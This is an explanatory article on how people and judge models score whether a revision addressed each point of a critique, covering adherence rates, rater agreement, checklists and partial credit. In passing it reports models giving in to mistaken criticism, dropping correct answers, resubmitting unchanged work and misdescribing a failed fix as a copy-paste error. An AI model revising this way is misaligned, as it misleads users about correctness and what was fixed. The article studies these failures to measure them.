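# Scoring whether a revision addressed each point of a critique

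## What is scored when a revision answers a critique

Scoring a revision for adherence means deciding, point by point, whether a new version of a text or program does what a critique of the earlier version asked. The original is often written by a language model, and a person or another model then writes the critique, which lists what is wrong or what should change. An editor can check one manuscript by eye, but researchers now check hundreds or thousands of revisions, because many language-model systems work by drafting, taking feedback and trying again.

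A *point* is one request or complaint within the critique, small enough to judge by itself. *Adherence* is the degree to which the revision does what the critique asked, whether or not the critique was right. A *verdict* is the decision on one point, given either as yes or no or as a grade such as yes, partly, no. A *rater* is a person who gives verdicts, and a *judge* is a language model that gives them. The *adherence rate* is the share of points with a verdict of "addressed", over one revision or many. Raters and judges often work from a *checklist*, a list of separate questions that together cover the critique.

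### A drug-trial summary

Suppose a model writes a 150-word summary of a drug trial, and an editor sends back four criticisms. The model returns a 120-word revision.

| Point in the critique | What the revision contains | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Give the sample size | The sample size | Yes |
| (b) Stop claiming that the drug cures | "effectively cures" in place of "cures" | No |
| (c) Cut to under 100 words | 120 words | No |
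| (d) Explain why control patients dropped out | "the reasons why control patients dropped out are explained", and no reasons | No |

The adherence rate is one in four, or 25%.

A program can check point (c), which needs only a word count. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test suite from such points: a required number of words, a word that must end a given sentence, a limit on sentence length. Fixed rules check each draft and report every remaining violation. The researchers still had to decide beforehand how to count words and where sentences end.

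Point (a) is nearly as easy to score, since the rater checks whether the revision gives a number. But the number may be wrong, or it may count the patients who enrolled when the editor wanted those who finished. Only a rater who has the trial paper can catch these errors.

Scoring point (b) requires considering what the new wording means. "Effectively cures" might mean that the drug cures well or that it in effect cures, and on either reading the summary still claims a cure. But the edit is at the exact word the editor complained about, so a judge that compares the two versions will find a change in the right place.

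Point (d) is hard for a different reason, because the rater has to notice that something is missing. The new sentence has the right topic and most of the editor's own words, but it gives no reason. Wording from the critique that turns up again in the revision is an *echo*, whether or not the revision meets the request.

Real revisions fail like this too. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) describes a task in which a model plays a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. To pass, the model must refuse and explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but gave the netball team as its reason. The feedback pointed out the missing reason, but each later attempt only reworded the refusal and cited the netball team again, so all five attempts failed.

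### Wrong verdicts, and agreement between raters

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. *False credit* means marking a point "addressed" when the revision did not address it. A judge that accepts the edits for (b) and (d) gives false credit twice, which raises the adherence rate from 25% to 75%. *False denial* means marking a point "not addressed" when the revision did address it. If the model had deleted the sentence about curing, it would have fully addressed point (b), but a rater looking for softer wording might find none and mark it "no".

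To call a verdict wrong, one needs a correct verdict to compare it with, and for points like (b) the only candidate is usually another reader's opinion. So researchers have two raters judge the same points and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

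Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose two raters judge 100 points. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, only the first says yes to 10, and only the second says yes to the other 10. Observed agreement is 80%. Each rater said yes to half of the points, so by chance they would both say yes a quarter of the time and both say no a quarter of the time, which makes chance agreement, $p_e$, 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

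The same raw agreement can give a different kappa. Yen and colleagues had two language models sort 165 revisions by how much of the feedback each one met. The two models also agreed on 80%, but kappa was 0.73 because they chose among more than two categories, which makes chance agreement rarer. Kappa can also drop sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows that the verdicts are right. Two raters who are both misled by the sentence in (d) agree perfectly, and two models from the same family, as these were, may well be misled by the same things.

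### Adherence is not quality, correctness or preservation

People who look at a revision usually also want to know whether it is better than the alternative, whether the critic was right, and whether it damaged the rest of the text. The answer to each of these can differ from the answer to whether the revision addressed each point of the critique.

**Overall quality.** In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to hard technical questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each. For instance, it dropped the condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each corrupted answer twice, once with feedback explaining the fix and once without feedback. The same judge decided whether each revision had addressed the feedback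 and, separately, compared the two revisions and picked the better one overall.

In 205 cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and the judge preferred the fixed version in just 54.6% of them. In 215 comparable cases with feedback from real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed version 34.0% of the time.

For the planted errors, this preference is hard to defend as a matter of taste, because only the rejected version contains the fix. The real conversations are less clear, since a user's complaint may be minor and a revision that ignores it may still be the better answer. The adherence verdicts are also less reliable there. Their agreement with human annotation had a kappa of 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real feedback. The judge was also instructed to consider whether the revision had introduced new errors when giving the "addressed" verdict, so that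 verdict doesn't measure adherence alone. Still, the result is enough to rule out using "which is better?" as a substitute for "did it do what the critic asked?"

A revision can adhere fully to a critique that is wrong. If no control patients dropped out of the drug trial, point (d) rests on a mistake, but a revision that invents three plausible reasons still adheres to it fully.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) illustrates the same problem with code that passes all 153 of its tests. A user complains about the code without naming a case that fails. One agent rewrites it and breaks three tests, while another keeps it and asks which case failed. The first agent scores higher on adherence but leaves the user worse off.

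Bui therefore scores whether the work meets each challenged requirement before and after the feedback. Breaking a requirement that was met, after mistaken criticism, is a *false reversal*. Fixing one that was unmet, after valid criticism, is a *successful correction*. One of his summary measures averages the share of met requirements that the agent kept and the share of unmet ones that it fixed. An agent that gives in to every complaint, breaking the met requirements and fixing the unmet ones, gets 0.5 on this measure. An agent that ignores every complaint also gets 0.5, although the two agents' adherence rates would be 100% and 0%, respectively.

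The gap is not hypothetical. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the researchers told chemistry models that their answers were wrong, regardless of whether they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and rescued only about 6% of their wrong ones. (Neither figure is an adherence rate, because a model that swaps one wrong answer for another has also done as it was told.)

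Yen and colleagues do take correctness into account when scoring. They label each request as valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid, and drop the invalid ones, such as a failed test that contradicts the task, before computing anything. This is sensible for comparing models, but their rates measure something slightly different from a rate over all points.

**Preservation.** The model could meet point (c) by deleting the side effects. Jiang and colleagues guard against this in their length tests by passing a draft only if it has the right number of words and keeps specified words and phrases.

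Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured the damage that revision does to longer texts. They tested five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each question came with a list of items that a good report should cover. The researchers took an item that the first report had not fully covered, turned it into a natural-sounding request, and asked for a revision. The *incorporation rate* is the share of requested items that the revision fully covers. The *break rate* is the share of items at least partly covered in the first report whose scores fell in the revision.

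Every agent incorporated more than 90% of the requested content. The break rate averaged 31%, and it was 21% even for requests about format alone, which should have left the content unchanged. For four of the five agents, the overall coverage score fell on all three sets of questions, even though the request had named something missing.

The two rates are not quite symmetrical, since a slip from full to partial coverage counts as a break while a gain from no coverage to partial coverage does not count as incorporation. Some of the breaks in that 31% may therefore be mild. They still seem real, because two of the paper's authors reread a sample of 30 and agreed with the judge's scores at least 95% of the time.

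Revisions can also undo earlier fixes. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research agent met 90% of the requests in its first revision, but two revisions later its report met only 66% of all the requests made up to that point. A verdict of "addressed" therefore applies only to the version that was scored.

### What people use the scores for

These scores are most often used to compare models. Yen and colleagues found that, of 842 revisions by a range of models, 44% met every valid request, 34% met some and 22% met none. Some of the revisions that met none can be scored without a judge, because the model returned its original answer unchanged. In coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash did this in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

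A fair comparison also has to control for the first draft, since a model that writes worse first drafts faces a harder critique. Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts to revise. On their length tests, Llama 3.1 8B still beat three other small models by 42 to 77 percentage points, so the gap did not come only from the drafts.

Another use is choosing training data. People give plenty of feedback in ordinary conversation, and a developer might want to train a model on the revisions that acted on it. Based on the figures from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a developer who kept whichever revision a judge liked better would discard many of the real corrections, so an adherence verdict is the more natural filter. However, their experiments involved no training, and they only expect the pattern to carry over to it.

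Scores can also determine when a revision loop stops. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the loop ends at the first draft that satisfies every constraint, or after eight revisions. Yen and colleagues stop at the first attempt that passes the whole task. Both rules require rechecking everything, including what passed before. Yen and colleagues found many revisions that met all of the latest feedback but still failed because they had broken something else. A loop that stopped once the latest feedback was met would have accepted them.

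False credit does the most harm in such a loop. If the judge wrongly credits (b) and (d) in the drug-trial summary, only the word count remains to be fixed. The next revision trims 21 words, the loop ends, and the summary goes out with "effectively cures" still in it. A false denial adds a round, and every extra round is another chance to break a passage that was fine.

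## Turning a critique into points and checking each one

Editors rarely send a numbered list. The note behind the drug-trial example might have read: "Nice opening. Please give the sample size and stop saying the drug cures people. It has to come in under 100 words, and readers will wonder why control patients dropped out." Someone has to turn this note into points before anyone can score the revision, and the adherence rate can depend on which points they choose.

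Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 1,035 revisions by a range of models. For each one, it listed the requests in the feedback and decided whether the revision met them. In the coding tasks, the feedback was a report of failed tests. In the instruction-following tasks, it was a grader's verdict on each requirement. In DKR, a set of tasks on specialist knowledge, it was a list of questions about the draft from a critic model.

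### Splitting the critique

"Nice opening" contains no request, so it is not a point to check. The next sentence contains two requests joined by "and", and the remark about readers is also a request.

*Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), which describes a system that helps researchers answer peer reviews, gives explicit rules for dividing a review into points. The system discards generic praise and comments that nobody could act on. It splits a sentence that calls a method both slow and inaccurate into two points. It keeps requests for comparisons with two baselines separate because each needs its own experiment. It merges complaints only when they raise the same objection and the same reply would answer them. These rules are for planning a reply, but a similar test works for scoring, where two requests are separate points if a revision could meet one and miss the other.

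Deciding how finely to split a critique still takes judgement. Suppose point (a) became two points, the number of patients on the drug and the number in the control group, and the revision gave both. The adherence rate would rise from one in four to two in five, though the revision is the same. Whoever makes the list should therefore finish it before reading the revision. The judge in the study by Yen and colleagues already had the revision when it listed the requests. Two judges can also produce different lists, so their results are hard to compare point by point. That may be why the researchers report agreement on a category for the whole revision instead.

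Feedback in the form of questions is especially hard to split into points. In one example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast package for ethical problems and then criticised its own review. The critique included a question about whether any language "paints a whole category of people". The question reflected a requirement to flag damaging generalisations about groups, but a reader without the grading rubric might take it as a complaint about the review's own wording.

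### Setting requests aside

Some requests should not count. Yen and colleagues dropped individual requests that their judge labelled invalid. They also excluded 62 revisions on four faulty coding tasks, where the tests called a function that the task description never named, and another 131 revisions whose feedback contained no valid request, which left 842. If they had kept the 131 and counted them all as meeting no request, the share of revisions that met no request would have been 33% instead of 22%.

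The judge had to score even unclear requests. If the editor had also asked for a "punchier" summary, the judge would have had to answer yes, partly or no, although almost any rewrite could pass as punchier. It seems safer to score unclear requests but report them separately. Discarding them is also risky, because a judge that has read the revision may tend to call requests unclear when the revision failed to address them.

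### Wording each item

Each remaining point becomes a question that a reader can answer from the text. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has checklists for 1,000 problems in fields from law to chemistry, with about ten yes/no questions per problem. When a problem came with only a reference answer, language models drafted the questions from it and the researchers revised them. The researchers told the models to keep overlap between questions low and to ask about specific elements of a good answer, since a question about general clarity or logic leaves too much to the reader's judgment.

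Point (d) shows why specific wording matters. A grader could answer yes to "Does the summary mention why control patients dropped out?" because of the sentence that merely announces an explanation. That mistake is less likely if the question is "Does the summary state at least one reason why control patients dropped out?"

Some items in even careful checklists break the checklists' own rules. One item for a statistics problem checks whether the response gives the right truth value for all six statements, so a response with five right gets the same "no" as one with none right. For an ecology problem, one item requires the response to list only the three correct groups of species, and another requires it to avoid incorrect groups. Any answer that passes the first also passes the second, so one correction counts twice.

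*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a paper on learning experts' criteria from their comments on a text, requires each criterion to include when to apply it, when not to, and one to three examples. These would be useful additions here. For (d), the exclusion could be "Do not count a sentence that only says reasons exist."

### What the judge sees and what stays hidden

For each revision, Yen and colleagues showed their judge the task, the rubric, the earlier attempts with their feedback, the criticised attempt with its feedback, and the next attempt. They also included a *line diff*, which lists the lines that differ between the last two attempts. They hid which model wrote the attempts, which run they came from, and every pass or fail verdict. No batch contained two revisions from the same run.

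Hiding the verdicts matters because the researchers later compared adherence with success on the task, and found that revisions that met none of the requests almost never passed. If the judge had known which attempts passed, it could have marked them more generously and so created part of this link itself. A judge with the rubric can still guess whether an attempt would pass. Hiding a model's name also leaves its style visible, and three of the models studied were Claude models, like the judge.

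The line diff makes an unchanged answer obvious. In one coding task, the feedback showed a test calling a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name the task description had omitted. Qwen3 Coder Flash sent back the same code twice. In its next attempt, it changed the code and described the mismatch as "a copy-paste error", but kept the function's old name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same feedback, renamed its function and passed.

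A diff can also contain many changes that nobody asked for. GPT-5.2, playing an advisor on side jobs, was supposed to decline an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that it had answered the question. Its revisions still answered it and changed only the recommended job, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. A judge that looks for differences will find many in these revisions, so it has to compare each one with what the feedback requested.

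### Evidence for the verdict

Yen and colleagues required the judge to quote the revision word for word as evidence. A program can check that each quotation appears in the revision, and all 2,029 did. This check rules out invented quotations, but it does not show that a quotation answers the request. In the drug-trial summary, for example, a judge could give credit for (d) and quote the empty sentence accurately.

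*ActReview* (2026) has a stricter rule, though it applies to authors' replies to peer reviews, not to revisions. A model matches each weakness in a review to the shortest exact passage of the reply that fully addresses it. If the passage is identical or nearly identical to the weakness, the model must write "No Response".

This rule needs some adjustment for revisions. The sentence in (d) repeats the editor's request and adds "are explained", which may or may not be close enough to the request to trigger the rule. But "the sample size was 240" also repeats the editor's words, and it is a proper fix. A better test is whether the quotation contains what the critique said was missing, which is a number for (a) and a reason for (d).

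If the revision deletes a claim, such as the claim that the drug cures, the judge has nothing to quote and can only report that it looked for the claim and did not find it. If the claim is still there, the judge should quote the words that make it, which in the example are "effectively cures".

Lee and colleagues instead forbade their judge to explain its answers. The output is short and easy to count, but nobody can tell which passage led to a "yes".

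### From verdicts to results

In the study by Yen and colleagues, the judge gave a verdict of yes, partly or no on each request. The researchers computed a category for each revision from these verdicts.

| Category | Rule | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | Meets none of the requests | 186 (22%) |
| Addresses some | Meets at least one request, fully or partly | 289 (34%) |
| Addresses all | Fully meets every request | 367 (44%) |

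These percentages are not adherence rates, because the middle category includes both a revision that fully meets nine requests out of ten and one that partly meets a single request.

The underlying per-point verdicts still preserve more information than a single verdict on the whole critique would. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), human raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether the edits to a story reflected the feedback. "Somewhat" covered both a draft that followed only half of the suggestions and a draft in which some edits had nothing to do with the feedback. You can't tell from that answer alone which of these the rater saw.

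Yen and colleagues read 31 runs by hand and used 14 examples to write the judge's prompt. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet then each labelled 68 practice revisions separately, and the researchers changed the prompt where the two disagreed. They froze the prompt before the judge labelled any of the revisions in the results, so they could not adjust it to get a preferred answer.

The agreement figures cover the three categories in the table and come from the real set, where Claude Sonnet relabelled 165 revisions. Kappa was 0.73 overall but only 0.53 on the DKR tasks, which supplied 290 of the 1,035 revisions. The critic's questions may partly explain the lower agreement, since each judge had to work out what change a question implied.

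A further pass by Claude Opus settled 69 disagreements without changing the conclusions. The two models agreed on the category for 80% of the 165 revisions and differed on only about 33, so the 69 presumably include disagreements on finer details. No person labelled any of these revisions, so nobody knows how often both models gave false credit.

### Starting from a fixed checklist

Yen and colleagues extract the points from the feedback. Another approach is to start with a checklist of points and write the feedback from it.

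Lee and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the problem, the answer and the checklist, and it marks each item yes or no. In the *guided* setting, a program turns each failed question into an instruction, so "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…". The model revises its answer and GPT-4.1 goes through the whole checklist again, a cycle that can continue up to a fifth answer. Echoes are a particular risk here because the feedback shares nearly all its wording with the item used to score the revision.

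The researchers checked their items in two ways. GPT-4.1 first applied each item to the reference answer, and they removed the 1.1% of items that the reference answer failed. This catches items that are wrong or too strict, but not items that every answer passes. Experts with PhDs then reviewed 854 items and judged 821 (96.1%) appropriate. The share was lowest in engineering, at 89.1%.

Those figures cover only the questions. Lee and colleagues checked the answers in a smaller test, where people judged 100 pairs of one response and one checklist item. GPT-4.1 gave the same yes or no as people on 90 of the pairs, and five other models matched people on 81 to 85. With only 100 pairs, a figure of 90% could easily be off by six points either way. The responses came from 18 models, and Lee and colleagues gave no separate figure for revisions.

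Chen and colleagues wanted feedback that sounds like a real user. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores a research report on each criterion: 1 if the report covers it, 0.5 if it covers it partly, 0 if it doesn't. The feedback comes from one or more unmet criteria picked at random, and the judge scores the same criteria again after the revision. For requests about content, the formula for the incorporation rate is

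$$\text{Inc} = \frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{c_i \in T_t} \mathbb{1}\left[s_{i,t} = \bar{s}_i\right]$$

Here $T_t$ is the set of criteria behind the feedback, and $s_{i,t}$ is the revised report's score on criterion $c_i$. The ideal score, $\bar{s}_i$, is 1 for content the report should include and 0 for content it should not. The bracket is 1 if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. If the feedback targets three items the report should include and the revision scores 1, 1 and 0.5 on them, the incorporation rate is two thirds.

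The conversational wording means that the agent reads something different from what the judge scores. Suppose a criterion requires both the number of dropouts and their reasons, but the feedback mentions only the reasons. A revision can follow the feedback exactly and still fail. Two of the researchers checked 50 pieces of content feedback and found 92% specific to the draft, 98% actionable and all natural. These checks don't cover whether the feedback includes everything in the criterion. Lee and colleagues largely avoid this problem by passing on the checklist item itself, but few users write feedback in that form.

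### Requests to remove something

A judge can easily give point (b) the wrong score because it describes something to remove from the text, while most checklist items describe something the text should contain.

Some of the rubrics that Chen and colleagues used give a negative weight to unwanted content, such as misinformation, and a score of 1 means that the content is present. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* also has the judge mark a criterion as "satisfied" when the problem is present, and the text then loses points, even though "satisfied" sounds like praise. Chen and colleagues found that their judge sometimes reversed the score, giving a 1 to a report that avoided the unwanted content.

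The judge's general instructions already explained that a criterion could be negative. The researchers added a reminder to each negative criterion that the score should be 1 only if the described content was present. They did not separate negative criteria from the rest in their later human check of the judge, so the check doesn't show how well the reminder worked.

In the drug-trial example, suppose the model deletes the sentence about curing. The criterion "the summary claims that the drug cures" should then score 0, which is its ideal score. A judge that gives 1 because the summary now looks right produces a false denial. If the judge made the same mistake on a first draft that never claimed a cure, the draft would appear to need a correction, and the model would get feedback to delete a sentence that does not exist.

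One solution is to word every item so that "yes" means "addressed". For (b), the question becomes "Is the summary free of any claim that the drug cures?" This wording is slightly harder to read, but the judge no longer has to remember that "yes" means "not addressed" for some items.

### Points the original already met

Critics sometimes ask for something the draft already contains. For example, an editor might overlook the sample size in a draft and ask for it, in which case an unchanged copy would meet the request. Yen and colleagues count such a request as satisfied if the next attempt still meets it. That fits the definition of adherence, but it lets a model earn credit without revising anything.

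Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing only criteria that the first report missed. This works as long as the judge scored the first report correctly. If the judge overlooked the sample size in that report, the feedback contains the same unnecessary request.

The problem with Lee and colleagues' final score is that it measures the share of all checklist items an answer meets, including items it met from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers met 72.5% of the items on average, so unchanged answers would also score 72.5%. After one round of guided feedback, the score was 94.7%. The revisions recovered at least 22.2 of the 27.5 missing points, or about 81%, which is much closer to an adherence rate.

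A "yes" on a point that the original failed shows that the revision meets the point, but it doesn't show that the critique made the difference, since the model might have fixed it anyway. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a first attempt at a DKR task had failed and counted how many the best later attempt met. Fresh attempts without feedback met 36.5% of them, compared with 73.8% for attempts with feedback from a critic that knew the grading rubric.

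Lee and colleagues gave the model only half of the checklist as feedback and scored the two halves separately. Models fixed most of the points in the feedback but had trouble fixing the rest. Scoring the points left out of the feedback is an easy way to estimate how much improvement would have come without the critique.

### The revision alone, or beside the original

For requests about content, Chen and colleagues show the judge the research question, the revised report and the criterion, but neither the original report nor the feedback. The judge has to find the requested content in the revised report and cannot give credit just because a passage changed. This helps in the "effectively cures" case, where comparing the two versions would draw the judge's attention to the edit.

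But separate scoring assumes the judge applies the same standard each time. In the podcast example, GPT-5.2's review had to use three fixed status labels. It met this requirement from the fourth attempt on, but Yen and colleagues note that the grader had also become more lenient about the labels. Such a change in grading can account for part of an apparent improvement.

Some requests can only be checked against the original report. Chen and colleagues also tested requests about format, such as varying sentence length or moving long background passages to an appendix. For these, they show the judge the original report, the revision and the feedback. They describe the result as a yes/no score, but the judge's prompt also allows 0.5 for partial compliance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also give their judge the original answer and the feedback when it scores a revision.

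A sensible compromise is to show the judge only the revision when that is enough to check an item. The judge also sees the original for items that require a comparison, such as "cut this by a third", and for checking which points the original already met.

### Scoring the drug-trial summary

The editor's note yields four points after the praise drops out, and each can stand alone.

| Point | Question | Evidence in the revision | Verdict |
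|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Does the summary state how many patients took part? | The sentence with the number | Yes |
| (b) | Is the summary free of any claim that the drug cures? | "effectively cures" | No |
| (c) | Does the summary have fewer than 100 words? | A count of 120 | No |
| (d) | Does the summary state at least one reason why control patients dropped out? | No reason found | No |

A program answers (c), so the judge never sees it. For the other three, the judge sees the new summary but not the old one, the model's name or any earlier score. Someone then checks the quoted number in (a) against the trial paper. The paper also shows whether any control patients dropped out. If none did, point (d) is invalid and comes off the list, and the same revision scores one out of three.

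## Overall ratings, yes/no verdicts and partial credit

Point (c) got a "no", although the model cut the summary from 150 words to 120, which is 30 of the 51 words it needed to cut. A rater allowed a third option might well answer "partly". Another rater might skip scoring the points individually and give the whole revision 2 out of 5. The choice of scale affects how often raters and judges agree, and it can change which of two models looks better at revising.

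### What each scale leaves out

An overall rating is quick, and the rater can consider problems that no point covers, such as two fixes that contradict each other. But two raters might both give a 2 out of 5, one because of the cure claim and the other because of the length, so their matching scores would be weak evidence that they judged the revision the same way.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn that a judge asked about everything at once may also blur separate criteria together, or let a strong impression on one criterion affect the others. Their open-source software for grading with language models therefore sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request.

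A yes/no verdict on each point shows which points remain open, but not how close the revision came to addressing them. If the critique asked for a summary of at most 100 words, summaries of 101 and 150 words both get a "no". A graded verdict keeps some of this information, but raters have to agree on where "partly" begins and ends, and someone has to decide how much a "partly" is worth. Each extra level adds another boundary that raters may disagree about.

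### Whether checklists bring judges closer to people

Much of the evidence for checklists concerns agreement between judges. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *REFINEBENCH*, blamed inconsistent ratings on subjective criteria combined with Likert scales (numbered scales such as 1 to 5). Their method breaks a criterion such as fluency into yes/no questions and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score. Across 12 judge models, average agreement rose by 0.45 and the scores varied less. According to a footnote in the paper, the 0.45 figure covers agreement among models, not agreement with people.

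*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, reports a similar result. When judges scored answers on a few abstract dimensions, the correlation between their rankings was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when the researchers wrote a checklist for each question and froze it before grading. Judges marked each item "met", "partial" or "not met", so consistency can improve greatly without yes/no answers. The researchers had not yet compared the judges with human experts.

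*From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist scores with people's preferences. The researchers had a language model turn doctors' comments on AI-written clinical notes into 25 yes/no questions. For comparison, a model wrote a 10-question checklist without seeing any comments. In 109 pairs of notes, the notes that clinical experts preferred scored significantly higher on the 25 questions, but the difference on the 10 questions was not significant.

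The longer checklist also predicted the doctors' star ratings more accurately (0.70 against 0.62). However, the predictions used the doctors' written comments, sorted by which questions they touched on, rather than the notes. Both results compare one checklist with another, so they show that the choice of questions matters, but they don't show that a checklist works better than an overall rating.

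Zhou and colleagues tested each question by taking ten notes that passed it and having them rewritten to fail. They dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the failures. This check would also be useful for scoring revisions, and the first draft already provides one test case, because it should fail every valid item in the critique.

The most direct test of whether judges need checklists gave mixed results. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges, from small open models to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o write the checklists in six ways, including shorter, longer and more specific versions. One way used the prompts from TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method in which a language model writes a checklist for each instruction. Furuhashi and colleagues cite TICK as evidence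 that such checklists make judges agree more with people, but say nobody had examined when a judge needs one.

They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and added one only where the ten answers varied. The judges did two tasks:

| Task | Human data | Effect of adding a checklist only to inconsistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two responses | 885 pairs | Significant in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method |
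| Rate one response from 1 to 5 | 250 responses, three experts each | Significant in none of the 48 |

When picking the better of two responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When rating a single response, every judge got both its best and its worst result with a checklist. No way of writing the checklist was always best. The TICK prompts were best for three judges when comparing pairs and worst for one judge when rating single responses.

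The human ratings may explain part of the difference between the tasks. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the experts' ratings from 1 to 5 correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. A checklist can't bring a judge close to the experts' ratings when the experts disagree this much.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones helped, using their smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In the rating task, the checklists that brought this judge's ratings closer to people's contained 56 items in total, while those that moved its ratings further away contained 1,472. About 41% of those 1,472 items did harm individually, though usually not much.

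Of the helpful items the researchers read, 60% restated something the task explicitly asked for, and about 30% covered something important that the task did not state. The researchers judged more than 85% of the harmful items usable, and most of those overlapped with items people had written for the same tasks.

This makes sense if a fair question can have little effect on a person's overall impression. An expert may hardly care whether a letter has about 250 words, even if the instructions asked for it. A checklist for adherence should still include that item, because the standard is people's judgment of that point rather than how much they like the whole text. None of these experiments scored a revision against a critique. Their results support using checklists for consistency, but they don't show how much checklists improve judges' agreement with people on adherence.

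### Two levels or three on the same items

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared yes/no with three-level grading on the same reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and three deep research agents wrote reports answering the questions. Nine people and three judge models decided whether each report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all. For the yes/no version, the researchers counted "partially" as "not satisfied".

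They measured agreement between the judge and people with *macro F1*. For each verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses that matched the people's verdict with the share of the people's uses that the judge found. Macro F1 averages these scores across verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

| Judge | Macro F1, yes/no | Macro F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
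| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems any better. Their results fit the second part of that conclusion, since the systems rank in the same order either way and the gaps between them are slightly wider without partial credit. Gemini's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%.

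The drop in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that guessed at random, but used each verdict as often as people did, would get a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, so some of the drop comes from the measure. Merging two verdicts also removes every disagreement between them. The researchers never asked the judges a yes/no question, and a judge without a middle option might have said "yes" to some of the cases that the researchers turned into "no".

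Merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" is strict on requests to add something, but lenient on requests to remove something when the criterion describes the fault. *ResearchRubrics* includes such criteria and subtracts points when a report meets them. If the criterion is "The summary claims that the drug cures", a judge might mark "effectively cures" as partially satisfied. Merging changes that to "not satisfied", so the summary loses no points, as if the claim had been removed. This is another reason to word every item so that "yes" means "addressed".

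The wording of the criteria mattered about as much as the number of levels. Adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by one to four points on a 100-point scale. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points.

In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and matched the reference answer 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly 38–58% of the time and was within one step 85–93% of the time. Kappa was higher for naturalness (0.72) than for factual accuracy (0.64), though the kappa for graded criteria gives some credit for near misses. Factual accuracy and naturalness are different things to judge, so the comparison can't show that the yes/no format caused the higher exact agreement.

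### When the order, labels or range of the scale change

The order and labels of a graded scale in the judge's prompt affect the verdict, though they shouldn't. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score responses from 1 to 5, with a description of each level. They then had the models score the same responses with the levels listed from 5 to 1 or in random order, or with letters or Roman numerals in place of the numbers. They set the models to give the least random output.

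GPT-4o gave a different score in 16–28% of cases, depending on the change and the set of responses. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 28–46%. The largest effect was on Qwen3-32B, which gave a different score in 52% of cases on one set when Roman numerals replaced the usual digits.

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o saw the levels in descending order, it changed 24% of its scores on the BiGGen Bench benchmark, by 1.2 points on average. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.58, and to 0.59 with random order. Qwen3-8B's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.48 with Roman numerals. An average over many responses can therefore hold up reasonably well even when a large share of the individual scores change.

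That is less reassuring for a critique with four points, where each verdict may decide what the model works on next. All of these scales had five levels, so it is unclear how often a "yes, partly, no" scale would have the same problem. A quick check is to ask once with the options in that order and once with "no" first, then have a person read the points where the verdict changes. *Autorubric* shuffles the options by default and attaches a fixed value to each, so an option's score does not depend on its place in the list.

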